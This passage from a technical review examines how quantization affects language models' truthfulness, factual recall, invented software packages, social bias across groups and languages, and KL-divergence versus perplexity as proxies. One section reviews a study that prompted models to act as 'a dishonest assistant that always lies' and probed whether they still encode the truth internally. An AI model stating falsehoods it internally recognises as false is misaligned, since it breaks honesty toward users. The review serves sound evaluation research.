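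| AWQ, 4-bit | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 75.4 |

No 4-bit build in the study lost more than 2.2 points on simple statements. On the common-sense set, five of the 11 lost more than two points, which is more than chance would normally explain with that many statements. The AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B lost 8 points there and 18 on "and" statements, while the GPTQ build of the same model lost almost nothing. At 2 bits, one Llama-3.1-8B build was at chance on negated statements. (The paper's text and table disagree about which of the two 2-bit builds did worse.)

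On the free-answer form of TruthfulQA, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave truthful answers 60.1% of the time, the AWQ build 59.6%, and the GPTQ build 59.2%. The share of informative answers fell from 27.5% to 23.3% for AWQ and 23.7% for GPTQ. Each of these drops could be due to chance, but both 4-bit builds of Llama-2-13B also became less informative. Because non-answers count as truthful, a build that can answer fewer questions can keep its truthfulness score by giving more non-answers.

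Fu and colleagues also multiply the two percentages into a combined score. One 2-bit Llama build scored 26.4, compared with 16.5 for the original, because it gave more informative answers and was about equally truthful. The higher score is therefore not good evidence that 2-bit rounding made the model more honest.

One suggested remedy is DoLa, which chooses tokens by comparing predictions from different layers. DoLa raised the AWQ Llama build's MC2 from 56.5 to 65.9, but it also raised the original model's from 58.7 to 66.5. In free answers, the original gained more than the build, and the gap in truthfulness between them grew from 0.5 to 3.3 points. DoLa may be useful, but it improves models in general and doesn't specifically undo the damage from quantization.

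### Telling a model to lie

Fu and colleagues then put an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction before each true-or-false question. The honest instruction was to tell the truth, the neutral one was to judge correctness, and the deceptive one described the model as "a dishonest assistant that always lies". They used GPT-4o to reword each instruction five times, which made 18 prompts in all. Answers stayed accurate and stable under the honest and neutral instructions, but the deceptive ones often led the models to answer falsely.

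The abstract of Fu and colleagues' paper describes quantized models as very susceptible to misleading prompts. But the same prompts also misled the 16-bit originals, and Fu and colleagues don't estimate how much more often, if at all, the quantized models were misled. Because the deceptive prompts call for wrong answers, a model that scores lower with them may be following instructions better.

A more realistic test would hide the pressure in the question, for example by mentioning that some people believe a false claim and asking for the model's opinion. Fu and colleagues leave that to future work. To measure the effect of quantization, such a test would have to compare the original and quantized models on the same questions.

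### Does a model that gives a false answer still know the true one?

Fu and colleagues recorded the models' internal activations just before the answer and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on them to separate true statements from false ones. They trained it on all topics but one and tested it on the topic left out. In the upper layers, the probe was almost perfectly accurate for both the original Llama-3.1-8B and its AWQ build, even when they prompted the model to lie. They conclude that quantized models "know" the truth internally while stating falsehoods.

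This follows from their definition, under which a model knows something if a linear classifier can separate true from false statements in its activations, but not from the everyday meaning of "knows". The researchers supplied the statements, so the probe tests whether the model can recognize a fact, which is easier than recalling it. The probe is also trained on labelled examples, and it may pick up information that the model never uses when it answers. In the refusal tests, some builds stopped refusing even though their refusal direction was almost unchanged, which shows how large the gap between a model's activations and its behaviour can be. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports similar probe results for three 4-bit models, but its true and false answers came from datasets, not from the models themselves.

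Changing the activations and watching the output gives stronger evidence. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, had models complete sentences such as "The capital of [country] is". The original Llama-3.1-8B completed 7,777 correctly, and its 4-bit GPTQ build missed 2,116 of those, or 27%. For Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B the share was about 12%. (These are losses only. Zhou and colleagues did not count facts that the build got right and the original got wrong, so accuracy fell by less than this.)

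The right answer usually stayed among the 4-bit model's top five choices. When Zhou and colleagues copied the original model's activations into the 4-bit model at the end of the subject's name, the right answer became much more likely, so the later layers could still use the information. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits recovered 68% of the missed facts, and also amplifying the output of its most confident layer raised the figure to 75%. Similar repairs failed at 2 bits.

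These results support the idea that many facts survive 4-bit rounding in a weakened form, but the recovery rates probably overstate how well the repair works. Zhou and colleagues selected facts that one particular build had missed, so almost any other build would have got some of them right. The rates also leave out any answers that the repair changed from right to wrong.

### Recalling facts

*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the net loss on 9,696 factual queries, such as who runs a company or who someone's mother is.

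| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 63.0–63.2% | 60.1–60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1% | 73.0–73.1% | 70.3–70.6%, and 25.2% with GPTQ |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 71.4–72.2% |

With this many queries, all the 4-bit losses are larger than noise. (Llama's GPTQ build appears as 8-bit in the results but as 4-bit in the study's list of files, so the table counts it as 4-bit.) The models retained well-known facts best. Every build of Qwen2.5-7B named all the capital cities correctly, while accuracy at naming people's mothers fell from 39% to between 32% and 34% at 4 bits.

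Llama-3-8B's loss of 5 to 6 points is larger than the 1 to 2 points that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B lost on MMLU in Lee and colleagues' 4-bit tests. The models and builds differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence that multiple-choice questions understate the loss of recall. A plausible reason is that weakened recall may be enough to pick an answer from a list but not to produce one.

The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B collapsed on Wang and colleagues' factual queries, probably because of a fault in the test. The same published file labelled 95.9% of simple statements correctly when Fu and colleagues used it, and it stayed close to the original model on Wang and colleagues' two-step questions. The AWQ file for that model did badly in Fu and colleagues' tests but normally on Wang and colleagues' factual queries. A single bad result is therefore a reason to rerun a build in different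 software before attributing the result to the weights.

Exact recall of training text may be more fragile than general ability. *Bits and Memories* (2026) found that a 410-million-parameter model quantized to NF4 lost nearly three-quarters of its memorized passages but a bit under half of its capability, as measured by perplexity. At 8 bits, it lost almost nothing. These results may not extend to larger models or to factual knowledge, since the model is tiny and reciting a passage is different from knowing a fact.

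### Inventing answers

In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen coding models invent software packages. Such inventions can cause direct harm because an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. They asked the models for commands to install packages in the programming language Go, and counted a package as invented if its web address did not load.

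On tasks from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, the smallest model's share of invented packages rose from 40.6% at 16 bits to 43.0% at 8 bits and 96.1% at 4 bits. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's share fell from 46.2% at 16 bits to 44.2% at 8 bits, then rose to 62.9% at 4 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model's share was 34.0% at 16 bits and 34.1% at 8 bits, but fell to 10.2% at 4 bits.

The last result may not be an improvement, because the 4-bit model named 1,655 packages, down from 4,185, and a model that suggests fewer packages may stick to familiar ones. Haque and colleagues say that 8-bit quantization consistently increases package invention, but their figures include decreases. They also acknowledge that some real packages have addresses that don't load. The tests do show a severe problem in the smallest model at 4 bits.

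There is even less evidence on whether quantized models admit ignorance as often as the originals. The changes in informative answers on TruthfulQA are one hint, and in the tests of confidence, some quantized models changed how often they treated a question as answerable. A direct test would count right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess before and after quantization, using the same categories as SimpleQA.

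### 8-bit builds and large recent models

The 8-bit results come from few models. Wang and colleagues found losses of 0.7 points or less in the five 8-bit builds they tested, and the TruthfulQA scores of Lee and colleagues' 8-bit Llama builds changed by no more than a point. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested whether models could find facts in a prompt that also contained similar, distracting ones. It found a small loss at 8 bits in two of three models and a larger loss at 4 bits in all three.

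There are also serious exceptions. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions about patient records correctly at 16 bits, 65.1% at 8 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits. Since 4-bit rounding is coarser, the 8-bit method or its software is a more likely cause of the drop than the loss of precision. The answers were in the records, so the test measured reading rather than stored knowledge, but a hospital that chose 8 bits as the safer option would have received many more wrong answers than with 4 bits.

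Published checks of quantized builds of large models released in 2026 tend to leave out truthfulness. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes official builds of a model that takes up 706 GiB at 16 bits. Its developers tested the builds on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, science, reasoning and instruction following. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) found that score changes in 4-bit builds of Qwen3.8 27B were within the noise on five similar tasks. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes hallucination in quantized models as "largely overlooked in prior work". The best measurements of factual recall still come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024, and applying those results to a model fifty times that size would be a guess.

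## Do the changes fall evenly across social groups and languages?

The changes are uneven. In a single 4-bit build, biased answers can become more common about one social group and less common about another while the overall bias score stays level. The groups affected differ from build to build, and no group is consistently worse off. The pattern is clearer for languages, where performance tends to drop more in those that were rare in the model's training data than in English, although large models often lose very little in any language. A developer who runs only English benchmarks can't detect losses in other languages.

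### How opposite changes cancel

An overall score is an average of the scores for each group, weighted by how many questions each group has:

overall change = Σ (group's share of the questions × change for that group)

The overall rate of biased answers can stay the same after quantization even when the rates for individual groups change. Suppose a test has 500 questions about older people and 500 about younger people, and the original model gives a biased answer to 100 of each. If the quantized model gives 150 biased answers about older people and 50 about younger people, the overall rate is still 20%, although the rate rose by ten points for older people and fell by ten for younger people. Changes in small groups are the easiest to miss. If only 100 of the 1,000 questions were about older people, a one-point fall on the other 900 would cancel a nine-point rise for older people.

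A scoring formula can cancel changes too. BBQ, a common test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions that don't give enough information for an answer. A passage might mention an older man and a younger man and then ask which of them is forgetful. The right answer is that it can't be determined. The usual score is

bias score = (share of answers that name a group) × (2 × share of those that fit the stereotype − 1)

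A model scores zero if it names a group in 20 of 100 answers, with 10 fitting the stereotype and 10 going against it. A model that names a group in 60 answers, 30 each way, also scores zero, even though it makes three times as many unfounded guesses.

### Fifty builds compared answer by answer

The 21% flip rate quoted earlier comes from a paired comparison by Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They tested ten chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each in five builds, one at 8 bits and four at 4 bits. The test used about 86,000 questions from 13 datasets. Nine of the datasets offer fixed options, and in the other four the model writes freely.

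Hua and colleagues used a permutation test to decide whether quantization had really changed a bias score. If it had no effect, it wouldn't matter whether an answer came from the original model or the quantized one. They swapped the two models' answers for a random set of questions, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled data produced a change as large as the real one. By this test, 17.8% of the changes in bias scores were significant, or 11.4% after correction for the number of tests. Scores were about as likely to improve as to worsen.

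Many answers flipped between biased and unbiased after quantization, even where the overall score did not change significantly. The flip rate was 13 to 14% on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% on FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations.

The lower figures are more reliable because those two tests have fixed options and need no grader. For free text, Hua and colleagues relied on Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. A graduate student checked 400 of its labels on three of the four free-text datasets. When the labels changed between biased and unbiased, the student agreed 85 to 90% of the time on one dataset, 55% on another and 40 to 50% on the third. Nobody checked the fourth, FMT10K, so the true rate there could be well below 21%. A small change of wording in the first turn can also alter the rest of a five-turn conversation without any change in the model's bias.

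As with flips in general, uncertain answers changed most, 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones. On BBQ, for example, 21% of the most uncertain answers changed, compared with 6% of the most confident. Hua and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to be less certain of its answers, and more of them then flipped after quantization. This is evidence that uncertainty makes answers more likely to flip, though the training may also have changed the model in other ways.

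Quantizing to 4 bits significantly changed 9 to 13% of overall bias scores, roughly four to six times the 2% that changed at 8 bits. These percentages don't directly measure changes in individual answers. Larger models were no more stable than small ones.

The most quoted result is that bias fell by up to 14.1 points for some groups and rose by up to 18.6 for others. These two figures come from different models, although the paper attributes them to one. The 14.1-point fall was on questions about short people in a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B. The 18.6-point rise was on questions about men in a round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where biased answers about women also rose by 17.0 points. Because that build became more biased about both sexes, it is poor evidence of uneven effects.

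Across the five builds of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers fell by 10.3 points on questions about short people and rose by 11.0 on questions about Nigerians. These are the most extreme of many groups and have only 64 and 40 questions, so a repeat would probably find a smaller gap. Averaged over all 50 builds, the change was −1.1 points for short people and +1.6 for men. A developer therefore can't use results from one build to predict which group will fare worse in the next.

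### Does bias rise or only move around?

Hua and colleagues found that bias changed in both directions, but Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, argue that quantization makes models more biased. They gave 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions to three models at five precisions, with five runs per question. The table covers the questions that the original model never answered with a stereotype, and shows how many of them the quantized version answered with a stereotype at least once.

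| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

These figures can only show harm, because they cover questions that never drew a stereotyped answer from the original models, which can't improve. On questions that the originals had almost always answered with a stereotype, stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. Across all questions, stereotyped answers still rose at 3 bits, from 17.5% to 24.2%, while "can't be determined" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. But these 3-bit models were clearly damaged, with perplexity up by 10 to 83%, and the average bias score was enough to reveal the problem. The evidence for a rise at 4 bits comes mostly from the one-sided figures.

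Hua and colleagues also used ambiguous BBQ questions, yet found almost no change in the overall score. How each team collected answers probably explains much of the difference. Rath and Maliakkal had the models answer with a letter, and the unquantized models usually chose the neutral option. When quantization changes an answer, it therefore tends to replace a neutral one with a guess about a group. This can add stereotyped answers, but there are few to remove.

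Hua and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the options' full wording, and the models gave the neutral option almost no probability. Typical uncertainty was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, the value for an even split between the other two options (log 2 / log 3). Most flips must therefore have been from one group to the other, and such flips can easily cancel out.

*QuantiBias* tests a larger difference in format, between choosing an answer and writing one. Its main model, Qwen3.6-27B, refused about 98% of harmful requests and answered about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly at every precision from 16 bits down to about one. The open-ended test, run in eight languages, uses requests that leave room for a stereotype without asking for one. Claude Sonnet-5, the judge, found stereotypes in 23.8% of responses from the 4-bit build, 26.7% from the 2-bit and 26.6% from the 1-bit.

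This is good evidence that a model can pass a multiple-choice bias test and still write stereotypes. The evidence that quantization causes them is weak, because the open-ended test has no 16-bit run and the rate barely rose when precision dropped below 4 bits. A smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, recorded a rise from 4.2% to 7.8%, but it belongs to the same family as the model under test and missed most of what Claude flagged. *QuantiBias* calls the increase provisional, although its abstract presents increased bias as quantization's main side effect.

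A second open-ended test, in which the model continues a biased text, gives stronger evidence of a rise in bias. The share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% in the 4-bit build to 23.0% in the 2-bit build with Claude as the judge, and from 3.5% to 21.9% with the smaller judge.

*QuantiBias* explains the contrast between formats by margins. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests and to choose the neutral option, so the models do both by wide margins. They rarely train a model not to volunteer a stereotype in ordinary prose, so that behaviour has a narrow margin. With m as the margin in favour of the unbiased response, the earlier formula for flips gives

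share of biased responses = average over prompts of Φ(−m/σ(b))

Suppose the noise σ(b), which doubles with each bit removed, is 0.25 at 4 bits. A response with a margin of 0.5 turns biased 2% of the time at 4 bits, 16% at 3 bits and 31% at 2 bits. With a margin of 3, the chance is only about 0.1% even at 2 bits.

The same formula can explain why the studies conflict. When the margin m is negative, the model leans toward the biased response, and noise makes it less biased. Bias should therefore rise overall if a model leans narrowly toward the unbiased response on most prompts, and shift between prompts without rising overall if its leanings are evenly divided. *QuantiBias* did not measure the margins, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

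Format doesn't explain all the differences. Qwen3.6-27B held steady on ambiguous BBQ questions down to one bit, while Rath and Maliakkal's three smaller models gave fewer neutral answers to the same kind of question at 3 bits. The larger model may have wider margins between answers on these questions, or it may have seen BBQ in training. The effect of quantization also depends on the kind of bias. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more stereotyping and unfairness after quantization but less toxic language, so a single score combining them could stay level even though each had changed.

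### Which languages lose most?

The broadest recent evidence comes from translation. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on translation between English and 55 languages. The table shows how four 4-bit methods changed the scores of the two 8-billion-parameter models when translating into English. The scores come from COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. A COMET point can mean different things in different languages, so small gaps between columns tell us little. (AutoRound is a method that uses sample text to learn which way to round each weight.)

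| Build | French | Japanese | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | −0.6 | −1.1 | −4.0 | −9.3 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NF4 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −7.7 | −9.7 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K_M | +0.1 | −0.8 | −4.2 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoRound | −0.4 | −1.6 | −11.2 | −4.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AWQ | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, NF4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
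| Qwen3-8B, Q4_K_M | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AutoRound | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |

Llama lost 3 to 11 points in Bengali and Malayalam, while Qwen lost less than one. Qwen3 officially supports both languages and Llama 3.1 supports neither, so exposure in training probably matters more than the script. Marie and Fujita conclude that quantization does more damage in languages the model already handled worse. Zulu doesn't fit that rule well, since it was Llama's weakest language here but Llama's score in it fell only 0.6 to 2.1 points.

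Lost precision doesn't fully explain the Bengali losses either. A 2-bit GGUF build of Llama scored 70.2 in Bengali, higher than the 4-bit Q4_K_M build, which scored 68.0. A fault in particular builds, such as often replying in the wrong language, would explain this better than a gradual decline in Bengali ability as precision falls.

Larger models did better. In Llama-3.3-70B, three of the four methods stayed within 0.6 points of the original in all six languages that Marie and Fujita report in detail. The fourth, NF4, lost 4.4 points in Bengali and 6.2 in Zulu but under one point in French, Japanese and Polish. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) reports that 4-bit versions of newer small models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, failed to produce valid answers in some low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

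The choice of measure affects how uneven the damage looks. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, used GPTQ to quantize Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits. Perplexity rose to 1.35 times the original's in English, 3.0 times in Japanese and 3.5 times in Korean. But accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU fell by about the same amount in all three languages, by 22.9 points in English, 21.4 in Japanese and 21.9 in Korean. Guessing scores 25%, and the original model's accuracy was lower in Japanese and Korean, so similar drops removed more of its lead over guessing in those languages. The quantized model kept 42% of that lead in English, 21% in Japanese and 12% in Korean.

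A study of Bangla (Bengali) shows how difficult it is to attribute lower scores to quantization without an English comparison. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) compared 8-bit builds with full-precision models on five Bangla tests. Qwen2.5-7B's score changed by at most 0.6 points on any of them. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.5 points on Bangla MMLU and less than one point on the others. The 2.5-point loss could be chance, since the test had only 729 questions.

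GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 44.0% to 18.8% on a five-option test of common sense and from 58.4% to 26.8% on a four-option science test, about what guessing would achieve on each. It lost only three points on a yes-or-no reading test, so Hossain and colleagues suggest that reading comprehension is more robust. But the original model scored just 53.9% on that test, where guessing would get about 50%, so its score had little room to fall.

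Rounding to 8 bits probably didn't cause that collapse, because OpenAI released gpt-oss at about 4 bits per weight. The quantized file's name includes "ShiningValiant3", which suggests a fine-tuned version rather than a plain copy. Without English tests, the results can't show whether the damage was specific to Bangla.

### Is English calibration data to blame?

GPTQ and AWQ builds usually rely on English calibration text, a possible cause of uneven changes across languages. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) tested this by quantizing Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits many times, changing the language of the calibration text but keeping the amount the same. The table shows how much perplexity rose above the original model's on Wikipedia articles in five of the ten languages tested.

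| Language | Plain 4-bit rounding | GPTQ, English data | GPTQ, data in ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| French | 11% | 17% | 9% |
| Chinese | 16% | 29% | 13% |
| Swahili | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| Hausa | 42% | 73% | 30% |

When GPTQ was calibrated on English data, the other four languages lost more than they did under plain rounding, which uses no calibration data. Adding more languages to the calibration data made them lose less than under plain rounding. English calibration data therefore causes some of the extra loss in these languages, but not all of it, because plain rounding also hurt Hausa three times as much as English.

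Calibrating on the target language alone isn't a reliable remedy. GPTQ models calibrated only on Swahili text did worse than English-calibrated ones in all ten languages, including Swahili. The effect of calibration language on accuracy is also less certain than its effect on perplexity. On the multilingual MMLU, GPTQ models averaged 48.9% when calibrated on English and 50.2% when calibrated on ten languages, a difference that could be due to chance.

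Calibration language matters much less for other methods. Average perplexity in Chimoto and colleagues' AWQ builds stayed between 14.5 and 15.0 whichever calibration language they used. Marie and Fujita calibrated GGUF builds of Llama-3.1-8B on English or Bengali text, and the Q4_K_M builds scored 75.1 in translation into Bengali with either. At 2 bits, calibrating on Bengali instead of English raised the score from 44.9 to 48.0. NF4 uses no calibration data, yet it caused some of the largest losses in Bengali and Malayalam.

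In the other studies, English calibration is only a possible cause. Thomas blames it for the 3-bit losses but calibrated every build on English, so there was nothing to compare them with. Hossain and colleagues raise it as a possible reason for GPT-OSS's collapse, but the calibration data for that build is undocumented.

Part of the language gap may come from the model's vocabulary. The model scores each token by combining its current activations with that token's row of weights in the output layer. Rows for rare tokens tend to be short and close together, so rounding can silence some of them, meaning that other tokens always outscore them. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that 8-bit rounding of the output layer silenced 3,827 tokens from written languages in a Qwen vocabulary. Of these, 266 were in Latin script, 964 in Korean, 603 in Chinese and 578 in Thai. Better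 calibration text would not necessarily prevent this.

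## Would perplexity or KL divergence be a better proxy?

KL divergence is a better measure than benchmark accuracy for comparing builds of the same model, because changes in opposite directions can't cancel out. Perplexity is a smaller improvement over accuracy, because it does allow such changes to cancel out. Neither measure can show that a build still refuses the same requests as the original, because testers report both as averages over a sample of text, and an important decision can change while the average barely moves.

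### Two worked cases

At each position in a text, KL divergence compares the original's next-token probabilities, p, with the build's, q:

KL = Σ p(token) · log( p(token) / q(token) )

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Testers usually report the mean KL over thousands of positions.

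Suppose only three tokens are possible. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the quantized model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms of the KL divergence are 0.108, −0.081 and 0, which sum to 0.027 nats, although both models rank the same token first.

Now suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the quantized build gives them 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30. The KL divergence is only 0.001 nats, over 20 times smaller than in the first case. But the top token changes, so a model that always picks its top token would write something different, unlike in the first case. The original's margin between its top two tokens was 0.5 in the first case and 0.02 in this one.

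KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends weighting by the original's probabilities, as the formula does, so that disagreements count most on tokens to which the original gave high probability. One drawback is that KL has no upper limit, so a single position can dominate the mean if the build gives almost no probability to a token that was likely under the original.

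Measuring KL divergence can take a lot of storage. llama.cpp records the original model's outputs once and compares each quantized version with that recording. The recording takes about 485 KB per position for a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, according to *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026). Keeping only the 60 most likely tokens cuts this to 480 bytes per position and leaves out tokens that the model would almost never write.

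Software can also miscalculate KL divergence. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard KL function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on two near-lossless 8-bit builds. In 16-bit arithmetic, the function understated the mean KL divergence by 19.0% for one build and 4.4% for the other, and it gave impossible negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. It was least reliable for the builds closest to the original, which developers most want to tell apart.

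### How perplexity can stay level

Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next in the test text. If the original model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the quantized model gives them 0.25 and 0.4, the product is 0.1 for both models. Both therefore have a perplexity of 3.16, even though one probability halved and the other doubled. If each position had only two possible tokens, the mean KL divergence would be 0.118 nats, because KL divergence is positive at both positions and the changes don't cancel.

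Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for every token in a set of Wikipedia articles and found that quantization looked like symmetric noise added to the original model's values. Such noise leaves the average log-probability unchanged, however strong it is. They offer this as an analogy, which is inexact because a model's probabilities must still add up to one. In practice, perplexity usually rises slightly, as it did in all 13 of Kurt's builds.

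The choice of test text explains much of the difference between the two measures. If the text were sampled from the original model, the expected rise in log perplexity would equal the mean KL divergence. But testers mostly use Wikipedia articles, which are a poor evaluation set for instruction-tuned models, according to Qwen's documentation.

Kurt uses the llama.cpp comparison to argue that perplexity is not enough to choose a build. Three of the 5-bit builds have the same perplexity but different scores.

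| Build | Perplexity | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q5_0 | 7.43 | 79.08 | 80.14 |
| Q5_1 | 7.43 | 78.47 | 79.79 |
| Q5_K_S | 7.43 | 75.66 | 79.50 |

The spread on instruction following (IFEval) is 0.64 points, which is well within noise. The 3.42-point gap in mathematics is larger, but GSM8K has only 1,319 problems, so chance alone can produce a gap of about three points between two builds. The comparison therefore suggests, but does not establish, that perplexity can miss a loss in mathematics.

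One argument for perplexity is that an earlier evaluation, cited by Chang and colleagues, found it a reliable guide to quantized models' benchmark results. This makes it useful to a developer who wants to use less compute than the benchmarks require, but it doesn't help much in assessing behaviour that the benchmarks leave out.

### Does KL divergence track changed answers?

Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and the flip rate on MMLU, so ranking models by either measure would give almost the same order.

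This correlation is strong evidence for a narrow claim. Dutta and colleagues computed KL on the answer options of the same questions whose flips they counted, so the correlation doesn't show that KL on Wikipedia text predicts flips in mathematics or refusals. Their builds also ranged from nearly lossless to badly damaged, which makes them easier to rank than builds that are all nearly lossless.

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where accuracy and flips both fail. They tested five models on four benchmarks at 16 bits and in five GGUF formats. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B answered "true" every time at every precision, down to about 2 bits. Both scored 62.2% throughout, the share of questions where "true" is correct, and no answer flipped.

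A probability-based measure can still detect a change in a model that is not doing the task. But the 16-bit models were not doing the task either, so the test could not have revealed a loss of ability. Counting how often each model gave each answer would have exposed this problem without any extra model runs.

Qamar and colleagues used total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) because, unlike KL, it can't exceed 1. The table gives their MMLU results for two 4-bit formats, the older Q4_0 and the newer Q4_K.

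| Build | Accuracy, original → build | Flips | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K | 32.1% → 32.2% | 2.48% | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_0 | 32.1% → 32.1% | 2.94% | 0.221 |
| Teuken-7B, Q4_K | 31.1% → 30.3% | 3.92% | 0.143 |
| Teuken-7B, Q4_0 | 31.1% → 30.3% | 4.58% | 0.541 |
| Mistral-7B, Q4_K | 33.5% → 32.8% | 3.46% | 0.015 |
| Mistral-7B, Q4_0 | 33.5% → 31.9% | 6.08% | 0.030 |

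Within each model, the build with the larger divergence also flipped more answers, even where accuracy was the same. This relationship did not hold across models. Mistral's Q4_0 build had the most flips but a divergence (total variation) of only 0.030, while Llama's Q4_0 build had half as many flips and seven times the divergence. A divergence cutoff that works for one model may be useless for another.

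One reason is that the two columns measure different things. Qamar and colleagues measured total variation on the first token after the prompt, over the whole vocabulary, but scored accuracy on the full text of each option. If a build becomes more likely to begin its answer with "The", total variation rises even though the model may still prefer the same option. They prove that grouping tokens into answers can never increase total variation, so it can be large over the vocabulary but small over the answers. The low accuracies are another reason for caution. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and Kurt's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5%, so this setup measured little of what the models know.

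### Why the tail matters more than the mean

Two quantized models can have the same mean KL divergence of 0.03 nats and behave very differently. One might have a KL of about 0.03 on every token and change few confident choices. The other might be almost unchanged on 99 tokens in 100 but make a drastic error on the hundredth, with a KL of 3, which is roughly the KL when a token's probability falls from 95% to 3.5%.

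In real builds, a small share of tokens tends to account for most of the KL divergence from the original model. *Task-Phase-Conditioned Expert Routing Is Not a Reliable Proxy for Quantization Sensitivity* (2026) reports a build at about 2.7 bits per weight whose mean KL divergence, 0.034, was about 20 times the median. Allocating the bits differently raised the 99th percentile from 0.437 to as much as 0.492, but the share of tokens with the same top choice as the original model fell only from 95.8% to 95.6%.

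Large KL values also tend to fall at important points in the text. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared 3-bit AWQ builds with their originals and found the highest average KL at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where a model's reasoning changes course. Mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest. The high-KL words appeared 0.57 times as often as the low-KL ones in the original's text and 1.15 times as often in the build's. The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat because it assigns each KL value to the word the build produced. When a build produces "Wait" where the original would have continued, their predictions must differ at that point.

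Mean KL divergence can also be small when a model's refusal behavior changes. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, a KL of 1 nat on that token and zero on the other 199 tokens of a reply gives a mean of 0.005 nats.

Quantization damage is concentrated in certain documents as well as certain tokens. Chang and colleagues measured how much quantization raised the loss on each of 10,000 web texts. On average, two quantization methods had about 675 of their 1,000 worst-affected texts in common, compared with 100 expected by chance. On the worst-affected tenth of texts, 3-bit AWQ raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 5.62 to 10.68.

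These texts would be hard to identify by reading. They covered all 24 topics in a standard classifier, and rare or surprising text was, if anything, less affected. But the methods damage many of the same inputs, so a developer could use one quantized build to find fragile texts and then test later builds on them. This works for loss on ordinary text but may not work for refusal, where different 4-bit methods have shifted the same model's behavior in different directions.

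### How build makers use these measures

People who publish quantized models now often report KL together with top-token agreement, the share of positions where the quantized model and the original rank the same token first. Mintlify's *llama perplexity*, a hosted copy of llama.cpp's documentation, gives a rough sense of typical values.

| Recipe | Mean KL (nats) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.00136 | 97.67% |
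| Q6_K | 0.00545 | 96.03% |
| Q5_K_M | 0.01076 | 94.35% |
| Q4_K_M | 0.03127 | 91.90% |
| Q4_0 | 0.07194 | 87.42% |

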